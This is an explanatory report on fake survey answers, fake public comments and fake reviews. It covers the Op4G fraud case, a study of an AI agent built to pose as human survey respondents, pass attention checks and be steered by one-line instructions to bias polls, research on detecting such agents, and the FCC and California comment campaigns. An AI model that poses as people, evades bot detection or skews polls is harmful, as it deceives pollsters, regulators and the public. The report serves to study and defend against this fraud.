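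Safeguards like YouGov's would not have helped Op4G's clients, since the company that was supposed to screen out fakes was supplying them. The scheme ended in 2023 because Kristen Tripphahn, who became Op4G's chief operating officer in February 2022, discovered the fraud about six months later and reported it. A language model could now do the ants' work for less money and with fewer people who could reveal the fraud, although an executive like Tripphahn might still discover it.

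At least three of the eight defendants have pleaded guilty. A judge set Frank Hayden's sentencing for May 12, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Illinois Man Pleads Guilty for Role in International Fraudulent Market Survey*. Hayden is a former leader of Op4G. Sentencing for Ryan Stoudt, Op4G's vice president for sales, was set for June 25, according to the department's *Third Man Pleads Guilty for Role in $10 Million International Fraudulent*. Retraction Watch reported both pleas in August but did not report that either man had been sentenced. The charges against defendants who have not pleaded guilty remain allegations.

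Most of the clients were market research companies, but the victims also included hospitals and universities. In June 2026 a medical journal retracted a 2023 study on how social media supports young adults with cancer. The researchers couldn't establish that their data were fake, but they no longer trusted their conclusions. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had hired Op4G in 2020 for a federally funded study of mindfulness. An FBI agent told him that some of the company's data were real but that nobody could say how much of his was real. Victorson discarded all his data and reran the survey. The main findings were the same, with slightly different numbers.

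## AI agents that answer opinion polls

Op4G had to pay its "ants" to pose as the people its clients wanted to survey. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) reports that a language model can do the same work for about five cents a survey. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a *synthetic respondent*, an AI agent that answers a survey while posing as a person. PNAS published the experiment in November 2025 and gave it a prize the following April (Dartmouth, *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, 2026). Researchers have since argued about how many such agents are answering real surveys.

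### How the synthetic respondent worked

The software combined an interface with a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The interface read each survey page, transcribing any audio and describing any pictures. The model chose the answer, and the interface entered it with human-like pauses, mouse movements and typing errors. For each survey, the model received an invented person's age, gender, race, education, income, state and party, and all its earlier answers. A general prompt of about 500 words instructed it to stay in character and imitate human limits. Westwood refined the prompt on two groups of questions and used it unchanged for the rest.

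The answers fit together well. Average rent rose from $591 a month among the poorest invented people to $2,154 among the richest. One 88-year-old reported having children but spending no time at their sports events because the children had grown up. Those who hadn't finished high school knew 30% of the state capitals, while those with postgraduate degrees knew 95.5%. Overall, the invented people knew about 75%, which Westwood concedes is still unrealistically high.

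Survey companies use attention checks to catch people who aren't reading the questions, for example by telling them to pick a particular answer. Westwood had a language model answer 20 such checks, each as 300 invented people. The model made ten errors in these 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17. It never answered that it had visited the moon or been elected president. It declined 97.7% of "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as writing Fortran code.

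404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that Westwood's agent "evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time", but the figure covers only attention checks. To save time, Westwood had the model answer the questions without the interface, so those trials didn't test whether its mouse movements and typing looked human. He also showed the complete system filling in a survey on Qualtrics, a widely used survey platform, but he didn't place it in a real panel in the experiment.

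It also lacked a human comparison group, which would have helped. *Just Be Human* (2026) rebuilt the answering part with the same model and prompt. In its survey, 84 of the invented people answered "I don't know" at least once, while none of the human respondents did. This difference makes the invented people easy to detect, but it is also easy to fix, and the researchers removed the "I don't know" option before testing their own detector.

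The wording of the answers may not reveal much either. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that existing detectors did little better than guessing when an agent completed a whole survey in character. Comparing answers from the same respondent raised the detection score from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A pollster would still make many mistakes at that level.

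### Telling the agent what to answer

Westwood then tested whether one added sentence could bias the answers. The model named China as America's main military rival in 86.3% of trials. When he added an instruction never to answer in a way that was negative toward China, that share fell to 11.7%, and the share naming Russia rose from 13.7% to 88%. The agent still answered in good English when he translated the whole prompt into Russian, Mandarin or Korean.

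Instructions to favor a party had a similar effect. In the model's answers, the Republican share of the 2028 presidential vote was 38.3% without an instruction, 97.3% when Westwood told the model to favor Republicans and 1% when he told it to favor Democrats. He also told it to keep reporting its assigned party truthfully. The mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents therefore stayed about the same, and a pollster who checked only that mix would not have noticed the manipulation.

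Even without instructions, the model favored the Democrat by 56.3% to 38.3%. Agents that answer surveys only for the rewards could therefore bias a poll by accident. If a race is tied among real respondents and such agents make up 5% of the sample, they would give the Democrat a lead of about 0.9 points. At the same share, agents instructed to favor the Democrat would create a lead of nearly five points.

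AI agents can also distort survey experiments. In a replication of a study on whether Americans are more willing to attack a dictatorship than a democracy, the model usually guessed the researchers' hypothesis. In its answers, support for an attack was about 34 points higher when the target was a dictatorship, compared with roughly 10 points among people in an earlier replication. Such answers would exaggerate the effect, whereas random clicking tends to hide it.

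### How few answers change the leader

Westwood's most quoted estimate is that between 10 and 52 false answers would have put the trailing candidate ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls had 1,599 respondents on average.

In a poll of n people, a candidate with a lead of m has m × n more supporters than the other candidate. Each false answer added for the trailing candidate closes the gap by one, so reversing the lead takes more than m × n of them. For example, a two-point lead among 1,500 people is a gap of 30 supporters, so 31 false answers reverse it. Westwood's range corresponds to leads of about 0.6 to 3.2 points. If the pollster stops at 1,500 respondents, so that each false answer replaces a real person's, 30 are enough.

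Westwood also estimated that 55 to 97 false answers would have moved the new lead outside the margin of error. He seems to have used the margin for one candidate's share of the vote. The margin for the gap between two candidates is about twice as large, and exceeding it would take roughly 90 to 130 false answers.

These figures describe polls whose results are already known, but a faker has to plan without knowing how the real respondents will answer. Suppose a candidate leads by two points in the whole population. In a random sample of 1,500, chance alone will put the other candidate ahead about 22% of the time. Adding 31 fake respondents who back the trailing candidate raises that to about half, and adding about 80 raises it to 90%.

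### Getting the answers into the poll

A faker also has to get the agents into the sample. Westwood says this would mean creating accounts and having the panel select them, and that polls which choose people by phone number or postal address are probably immune. In an opt-in panel, the fakes' share of the sample will on average match their share of the panel. To supply 30 of 1,500 respondents, they must make up 2% of the panel, or 2,000 accounts out of 100,000.

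Those accounts could distort every poll the panel runs while earning money for the faker. Westwood uses $1.50 as a typical payment for a survey, of which the faker would keep about $1.45. If each of the 2,000 accounts completed one survey a week, the faker would make about $2,900 a week until somebody noticed.

But fake panel accounts would be hard to get. The survey company Verasight says that a fake member of its panel would need a cell phone number from a major American carrier and details that match public records, such as voter registration or car ownership. It would also have to answer consistently from the same place without raising flags. Verasight is describing its own defenses, which may work less well than it suggests. Even so, a language model can supply only the consistent answers, not the phone number, the matching records or the location.

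Many pollsters set quotas for traits such as age and region. Quotas keep fake respondents out of groups that are already full, but a faker can claim to belong to a group with an unfilled quota, as fraudulent respondents did in YouGov's withdrawn churchgoing survey.

Weighting can help or hurt the faker. Suppose a pollster weights the poll with the two-point lead so that half the sample voted for each candidate's party at the last election. Among the real respondents, 96% of the leading party's past voters still support its candidate, compared with 94% of the trailing party's. If 31 fake respondents then join, all supporting the trailing candidate, the result depends on how they say they voted last time.

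| The fakes' claimed past vote | Weighted result |
|---|---|
| All for the trailing party | Original leader ahead by 1.8 points |
| Half for each party | Trailing candidate ahead by 0.1 points |
| All for the leading party | Trailing candidate ahead by 1.8 points |

Fake respondents who claim to have always supported the trailing party make that group too large, and the pollster shrinks it back to half of the sample. Those who claim to have switched sides keep their influence, and 16 of them would be enough to change the leader. Westwood's agents, which kept their assigned party but ignored it when choosing a candidate, would be closest to the middle row. A pollster could defend itself by asking members right after each election how they voted, because an account opened later would have no such record.

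### The argument over the threat

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accuse Westwood of conflating separate risks. Some people use a chatbot to help with their answers. An AI agent can also complete a survey by itself if a person gives it the link. It is much harder for an agent to keep an account in a managed panel without human involvement while the company compares its devices and behavior across many surveys. The researchers argue that Westwood showed an agent can complete a survey from a link, but warned about all online survey research. They sent the reply to PNAS in February 2026. The journal rejected it in May, and they published it themselves.

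They are right about what the experiment tested. Westwood himself writes that he does not "contend that synthetic respondents dominate online survey panels", though his title and his talk of an "existential threat" made it easy for readers to think so.

Their complaint that he withheld his code is only partly fair. He published the prompt and the code that generates the answers, so other researchers could rebuild that part. He held back the scripts that enter the answers into Qualtrics, to prevent misuse. But those scripts would have to get past a panel's checks on devices and behavior, so without them outsiders can't test the strongest version of his claim.

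Andrew Gordon, who co-wrote the reply, works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for academic studies, and David Rothschild used to advise it. Prolific benefits if researchers trust its participants, and its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says it has offered its own bot check since February 2026. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon argues that fraud pays only at scale, and that good platforms allow one account per person and limit how many surveys each person can take. He has invited Westwood to run his agent against Prolific's check. A public test would be more useful than more argument about what the agent might do.

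### Looking for agents in real panels

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), by Gordon, Rothschild and five colleagues, looked for AI agents among 5,200 survey respondents in 13 groups from ten platforms. Prolific's software checked whether a program was operating the browser, and the researchers also looked at six signs in respondents' behavior. The software flagged 11–16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and at most 1% on every other platform.

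Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported in April that Gordon had concluded even the flagged respondents were probably mostly older scripted bots, not language models. Their answers were inconsistent and often showed that they hadn't understood the questions, whereas AI agents that the researchers ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

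In an earlier trial, the software flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and didn't flag any of the 124 people. But the 125 surveys came from only five agents, which each took the survey 25 times, so the trial gives little indication of how the software would perform against an unfamiliar agent built to evade it. Prolific paid for the study. Two of the seven authors work there, and a third, Rothschild, is a former adviser. The other four told Retraction Watch that the company hadn't paid them. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to take part, objected that outside researchers can't examine the software.

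Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent measurement in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to learn how often humans fail them, and then to several AI agents. Five tests separated the two groups well. One checked for suspicious pasting and for typing that was unnaturally fast or even. Two hid instructions in transparent text that software reads but people can't see. The other two were a reverse shibboleth, which is a task that is easy for AI but hard for people, and Google's reCAPTCHA. The researchers then ran their survey on seven platforms.

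| Respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

These samples are small. The 6% on Prolific is 12 people, so the difference from the in-person group could be chance. MTurk's result is clearly different from the in-person group's. Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers at the end of July 2026.

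*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a PNAS commentary on the study, treats the range from 6% to 41% as the share of AI agents. That goes too far because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a person at home can also fail these tests by looking up an answer or pasting in text. People in a supervised room have little chance to do either. Such human failures probably also explain much of the gap between these rates and those in Gordon's study, which used software to check for automation.

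The same problem affects the study's evidence that agents distort results. Respondents who failed the tests were much more accepting of using AI to complete surveys, with an average rating of 2.47 compared with 1.04 for those who passed. But people who use AI to answer surveys would presumably also find it more acceptable, so the difference could exist even if every respondent who failed was human.

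*Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026) reports suspected bots in a different kind of study, an attention test that measured the reaction times of 39 Prolific participants. People's reaction times usually include some very slow ones, and each tends to resemble the one before. Several participants' times lacked one or more of these features, much like numbers the researchers had generated with a simple formula. This is weak evidence of AI because the researchers had no confirmed bots for comparison, the signs didn't all appear in the same participants, and some of 39 real people may have unusual reaction times.

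The panel company CloudResearch says it has found AI agents on its platforms. Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that fully autonomous agents make up less than 0.1% of the traffic there. Most were crude, but a handful were sophisticated and expensive to run. The company doesn't explain how it identified them, and its figure leaves out any it missed.

Surveys that anyone with the link can open seem much more vulnerable than managed panels. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an online survey that Australian researchers opened in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks, but in the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the new responses. A jump that large is easy to notice, but a few dozen fake responses would have been much harder to spot.

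Researchers have wrongly blamed bots for bad survey data before. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes studies from 2018 to 2023 in which suspicious MTurk accounts mostly turned out to belong to real people who gave poor answers.

### People who paste in AI answers

Much of the evidence for "AI contamination" concerns people who take a survey themselves and ask a chatbot for help. In a 2026 reply to Van der Stigchel and colleagues, Westwood and Samuel Frederick call contamination "real and substantial". They used typing speed and pasting to look for AI use on one platform, estimated a rate of 4.4%, and projected that it could inflate a result by 2.3 points. For that, the AI-assisted answers would have to differ from the others by about 52 points on average. A gap that large is possible on some questions,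 but it would be extreme for ordinary people who get help with a few answers. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that the reply doesn't include the questionnaire or the sampling method.

Other estimates vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found AI-assisted answers from under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk, in surveys totaling 250 people. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* put the figure at about 9% among 928 Prolific participants in 2025, based on their keystrokes. In a pilot study in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though that alone doesn't show they used AI. Open questions probably produce high figures because a chatbot saves most of the effort of writing.

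*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured AI use from workers' chat histories instead of guessing it from their typing or style. The study recruited 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched their donated histories to records of their 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions. That share did not rise measurably between December 2022 and February 2026. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

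The true rate may be higher, since three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services. Someone who runs AI agents under false names is also unlikely to donate the records. The study provides good evidence about ordinary participants but little about organized fraud.

It also shows how weak enforcement is. Researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions for payment, almost exactly the rate for other submissions. Workers got paid in all 60 cases where the instructions had explicitly banned AI and a payment decision was on record. Over half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice questions or other fixed formats, which Prolific's check for AI-written text doesn't cover.

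People who ask ChatGPT for an opinion to give in a poll are a smaller problem for the pollster than synthetic respondents. Each gives a false answer but is still one person with one account. An AI agent can pose as hundreds of people if its owner can get the accounts.

### Cost and deliberate manipulation

Westwood's agent gave plausible answers for five cents, but getting past good behavioral tests costs more. Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build agents that could complete their survey undetected. Six agents whose designers hadn't seen the tests failed every time. Another designer knew all the tests, used the coding tool Claude Code and could practice on the survey itself. That agent passed every test it attempted, but it did not attempt reCAPTCHA. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23, while human participants earned $1.

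At those prices nobody would use the agent to earn rewards, but the high cost may not protect polls for long. If the cost fell by a factor of 4.7 to 13 in a year, the range Roodman and Bye found for AI prices, the agent would cost between 48 cents and $1.33. Changing the tests would help, because the agent's designer relied on knowing them in advance.

Someone who wants to change a poll doesn't need to make a profit on each answer. Buying 31 answers at $6.23 each costs $193, a trivial sum for a political campaign or a foreign government. The main obstacle would be getting enough accounts into the panel.

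There is no public case of AI agents being used to change the result of an opinion poll. The field studies suggest such agents are rare on well-run panels, but they can't rule out a small, targeted attack. In the two-point example, fake respondents make up 2% of the sample, less than the 2.4% of real people who failed Zhang's tests in person. The two-point shift they cause would also look like ordinary sampling error unless other polls of the same race disagreed.

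Westwood still considers some polls reliable, and at a conference in Taiwan in July 2026 he named YouGov, The New York Times, the BBC and The Economist as reliable sources, according to Taiwan Empirical Survey Data Platform's *Conference Recap* (2026). He also predicted that fakers will eventually defeat every current method of detection. For now, it is easier to get a false poll into the news by making it up entirely, as Rahil Prakash did with a poll that had no respondents, real or synthetic.

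## Fake public comments sent to regulators

A regulator that invites public comments usually accepts them from anyone, whereas a pollster chooses whom to question. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal the 2015 net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. The New York attorney general's office reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021), an Associated Press story, gives the main figures.

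| Who submitted the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hired for the broadband industry's campaign | over 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old in California | over 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| An unidentified source, often using foreign mailing addresses | over 1.6 million | Against repeal |

Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021) calls nearly all of the 22 million comments to the FCC fraudulent, but investigators did not identify about 4 million of them as fake. The FCC's website had few if any defenses against automated submissions. A 19-year-old college student simply used a script to submit fake comments, according to Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

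### How companies invented supporters

Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on the campaign to repeal net neutrality rules, which also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. According to internal documents, the organizers wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover". The campaign used lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them. These companies were supposed to attract people with gift cards and sweepstakes, then ask permission to submit comments in their names. Nearly all of the companies made up the permission instead.

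According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, LCX Digital claimed that its advertisements had persuaded 1.5 million people to comment, but investigators found that it had copied about 1.4 million of the names from a stolen database dumped online in 2016. Most of the rest were names it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier.

The industry paid about 49 cents per comment, which was meant to cover the work of finding a real supporter. Copying a name from a stolen file costs almost nothing, so a lead generator that did this instead could keep most of its fee. Op4G's managers made money from fake survey answers in much the same way.

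The text of the comments was also cheap to produce. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes a campaign of 1.3 million comments that software assembled from interchangeable phrases. A sentence with eight slots and three options for each slot has 3⁸, or 6,561, versions, but anyone who compares a few hundred of them can see the pattern. Many other comments were exact copies. Kreps and Kriner report that only 6% of all comments were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of the total. At least ten comments were submitted under the name Elvis Presley.

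The attorney general's office reached settlements with six companies, which Insurance Journal (2023) lists along with the number of fakes each supplied.

| Company | Fake comments to the FCC | Payment | Payment per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, React2Media and Opt-Intelligence (2021) | about 5.4 million | over $4.4 million | 82 cents |
| LCX (2023) | 1.5 million | $500,000 | 33 cents |
| Ifficient (2023) | over 840,000 | $85,000 | 10 cents |
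| Lead ID (2023) | 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2 cents |

The last column overstates the penalties, because several of these companies had also faked comments elsewhere. LCX, for example, made up the people behind about 900,000 comments to two federal environmental and energy agencies. The comment counts may also overlap, because Ifficient passed on fakes that other companies had made.

Together the six paid about $5 million, more than the industry had spent on the whole campaign, but the broadband companies that financed it paid no penalty. Investigators said the organizers had ignored warning signs, but found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", so the companies had not broken New York law. A client that doesn't ask how a contractor finds 1.5 million supporters can therefore benefit from the fake comments while the contractor bears the legal risk.

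### Comments are not votes

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how most federal agencies make rules. As Weiss explains, an agency must consider relevant comments and publish its reasoning with the final rule. It doesn't have to side with the majority, and it may ignore nonsense, comments under obviously false names, and duplicates, so submitting more copies of an argument adds no legal weight.

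The FCC voted 3–2 to repeal net neutrality rules in December 2017, even though the fake comments that investigators identified opposed repeal by a margin of about 800,000. It had already proposed the repeal when it asked for comments, so the tally probably didn't change the result. The fakes did make it harder to tell what the public thought. Weiss cites estimates that over 99% of the roughly 800,000 comments that looked unique and authentic supported net neutrality. But people who write their own comments tend to care more than people who sign a form letter, so even that figure doesn't measure public opinion.

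A single well-argued comment can matter a great deal. Courts blocked changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, in Kentucky, Arkansas and New Hampshire after officials failed to address objections that commenters had raised. So the law gives a faker little reason to send a million copies of one comment, but some reason to send a few hundred different comments with invented evidence. An agency can discard duplicates more easily than a letter from a diabetic parent who describes losing coverage, and it usually can't tell whether the parent exists.

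Varied fake comments also take up staff time. At one minute each, reading 20,000 comments would take one person more than eight weeks of full-time work. An agency could use a language model to sort them by argument. That would reduce the reading but wouldn't show which personal stories were true.

### Two early experiments with language models

In October 2019 Weiss, then a Harvard student, tested whether a federal website would accept comments written by a language model. The site was collecting opinions on Idaho's plan to make some Medicaid recipients report whether they were working. Weiss took the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI had released that year, and trained it further on 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 states. The model produced 179,034 new comments, of which Weiss read 2,082 and kept the 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.

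A program on an old laptop then submitted the fake comments over four days, waiting a random time between them. After 897 comments, the website stopped accepting connections from the laptop's network address, so the program sent the other 104 through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. The fakes made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments on the plan. Weiss told the agency which comments were fake and withdrew them.

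Weiss recruited judges on MTurk to see whether people could recognize the fakes. The 108 who passed a test with easier examples each judged 20 comments, drawn from 50 fake and 50 presumably real ones. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance.

The judges saw only short comments, and Weiss had already discarded the half of the model's output that read badly. Newer models would make that selection largely unnecessary. The judges also had only the text, whereas an official with access to the website's records could have found 897 of the fakes without reading them, because they all came from one address.

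In a 2020 experiment published in 2023, Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, wrote others modeled on them. Legislators replied to the AI-written letters only about 2 percentage points less often than to the students' letters. The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care, but about 4 points lower for the AI-written letters on policing, taxes and reproductive rights.

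A reply is weak evidence that a letter persuaded anyone, or even that anyone read it closely, since an office may answer all its mail politely. But the experiment does show that legislators' offices weren't filtering out machine-written mail, although at least one legislator noticed that a letter from "Rebecca Johnson" claimed to be from a "single father". Politicians have long treated letters as a sign of strong feeling because writing one takes effort, and a language model removes most of that effort. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators should rely more on polls and town meetings. Because AI agents can answer opt-in surveys so well, polls would help only if pollsters chose respondents at random.

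### The campaign against gas-heater rules in California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules to move buyers from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have had sales targets for electric models, starting at 30% in 2027, and would have paid a fee for each gas heater sold. People could still have bought gas heaters. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. On June 6 the board rejected them 7 to 5, against its staff's recommendation.

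In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules had come through CiviClick, a company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The number comes from public records, the district's staff confirmed it, and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had already boasted of it in a trade magazine. Government Technology reprinted the story as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

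AI's role is much less clear. The newspaper acknowledged that it didn't know how the campaign had used AI, and CiviClick hadn't answered its questions. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) repeated that an "AI-powered platform" had generated the messages. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that Clevinger has since denied that the company used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it sells AI tools for personalizing messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, doesn't believe him. According to Planning Magazine, the district found the emails' language and metadata suspicious but did not conclude that AI had written the emails.

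There is better evidence that some of the emails used people's names without their knowledge. Staff wrote to 172 of the people named and got five answers. Two confirmed that they had sent a comment, and three knew nothing about it. The share of false comments among the 172 could therefore be anywhere from less than 2%, if everyone who didn't answer had sent their comment, to 99%, if none of them had. The district rightly said that it couldn't draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

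The agency could have learned more by contacting more people. If 10% of the emails were false, 30 answers from a random selection would have a 96% chance of including at least one denial. At the response rate the staff got, 30 answers would require writing to about 1,000 people, which is feasible with more than 20,000 names available. Phone calls might also reach people who ignore an email from an unfamiliar agency.

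Other signs are harder to interpret. Several messages appeared to be from different people but came from the same CiviClick address. This could indicate fraud, or it could be how the platform delivers mail for real supporters. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. The email probably came from a carelessly written template, but a real person may have agreed to send it.

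Clevinger says that CiviClick used its database to contact more than half a million people in the region. About one in 25 of them would have had to agree to send a message. That is possible, but LCX made a similar claim in 2017 about people who had never heard of its campaign. CiviClick could support its account by showing when and how each person agreed.

### Whether the emails changed the vote

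The client, public affairs consultant Matt Klink, said in a sponsored article in the same trade magazine that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference" and that the district's staff weren't used to so many emails. Klink makes a living from such campaigns, so the article also advertised his services. After the newspaper questioned him, he described the emails more modestly as one part of a larger effort and said that CiviClick had made it easy for people to contact board members about the rules' high cost.

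Klink hasn't said who paid. He is a partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the gas utility SoCalGas. The utility campaigned openly against the rules, but neither the Los Angeles Times nor Takemura presents evidence that it paid for the emails.

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Most items on the board's agenda get fewer than ten comments, so 20,000 would have stood out. The vote was also close enough that the rules would have passed if two members had switched sides. But the newspaper doesn't quote any board member who voted differently because of the emails, and the members had plenty of other reasons to vote no. Almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The U.S. attorney in Los Angeles had threatened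 to sue, and in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. It's reasonable to think the emails helped defeat the rules, but nobody can say whether the rules would have passed without them.

A board like this one is easier to sway with a large number of comments than a federal agency's staff is. Its members are elected officials and appointees, including city council members who have to face voters. They may see 20,000 emails as 20,000 angry constituents, whatever the emails argue. A regulator also usually has to justify adopting a rule in more detail than dropping one, so a member who wants to vote no can cite public opposition as the only reason.

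Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that the group asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate. ("Astroturf" campaigns are paid campaigns that pose as grassroots ones.) No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote about the case in March 2026. The board had sent the rules back to a committee, with no date for another vote.

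### Other suspected cases

In the San Francisco Bay Area, regulators received emails opposing other air-quality rules through Speak4, a company that also advertises AI tools. Takemura writes that ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle they had not sent them. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, sent through CiviClick, and the supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. As in Southern California, there is better evidence of false names than of AI use.

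In October 2026, *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (Sarwar, 2026) reported on bots in a consultation about vaping policy. The researchers who discovered the bots called this "the first documented instance" of large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation, but there may have been an earlier one. *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products*, in the Washington Examiner, reported that a single bot submitted 255,000 comments against vaping in four days when the U.S. Food and Drug Administration asked for comments on flavored vaping products in 2018. The newspaper's source was an outside group, Regulator Watch. Technical staff traced the bot to four network addresses, so it was probably closer to the college student's script than to an AI agent.

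### When a willing person uses AI

A comment is genuine if the person named on it agreed to it, whether or not AI wrote the text. Someone who asks a chatbot to put their objection into good English, reads the result and sends it has made a genuine comment. The 2017 comments under stolen names would have been fraudulent even if a person had carefully written every one. Software that looks for AI-written text therefore can't tell genuine comments from fraudulent ones. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), an article in the Administrative Law Review, distinguishes organized mass campaigns from comments that bots generate and comments under false names.

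Advocacy groups have offered form letters for decades, and officials recognize them easily. Tools like CiviClick's can give every supporter a different letter. If 20,000 people agree to have these letters sent in their names, the count of opponents is correct, but a board member may believe that each person wrote their own. The software may also add a detail that the sender never supplied, such as a child with asthma. Unless the sender read and approved the final text, they have consented to the opinion but not to the added evidence.

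The New York attorney general's office recommended that any company that collects or submits comments for others identify itself on each one. Under that rule, South Coast's board would have known before voting that more than 20,000 of the emails came from one paid campaign. The board still wouldn't have known whether the people named in the emails had agreed to them, and a company that invents supporters could also lie about its role.

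The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, proposes letting agencies disregard comments that bots submit fraudulently. Limiting the rule to fraud is important because a ban on all AI-written comments would also exclude people who need help with writing. The institute also recommends checking that a human is submitting each comment, and South Coast is considering such a check. It would stop a simple script but not a paid worker who enters other people's names.

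The Brennan Center also wants more public hearings, where a faker would have to send real people. About 250 people attended South Coast's meeting online or in person, and many of them opposed the rules because of the cost. Legal Planet's writer thought the speakers on both sides were all real. But a Friday hearing mostly attracts people who can take time off work or whose job is to be there, and the views of 250 attendees can't show what the district's 17 million residents think.

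## Fake product reviews and GitHub stars

Anyone who wanted to influence the South Coast board had to do so before a known voting date. Manipulating a product's rating has no such deadline, because the rating influences each shopper for as long as the product is on sale, even though it formally settles nothing. The stars that people give to software projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, work in a similar way. Programmers use them to choose software, and investors use them to judge startups.

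### How Amazon sellers buy reviews

For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio had research assistants join private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day in 2020 they found about 23 groups with about 16,000 members each, though many people probably belonged to several.

A seller posts a picture of the product and some search terms. The reviewer finds it on Amazon, pays the full price, waits about ten days and posts a five-star review, preferably with photos. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller added a cash payment averaging $6.24. Because the reviewer bought the product, Amazon labels the review a "Verified Purchase".

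Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs the seller $15. For each fake review, the seller gives away a $15 product and pays about $4.37 in sales tax, PayPal fees and Amazon's 8% commission, or $19.37 in all. An ordinary sale earns $8 after the commission, so the seller breaks even if the review leads to 2.4 extra sales. If the product cost $20 to make, the seller would need about eight. Leaving aside the risk of punishment, fake reviews are therefore most profitable for cheaply made products with high markups.

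Some sellers still use Facebook to offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews on Amazon and Google, according to the Canadian report *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026).

### What the reviews did for sales

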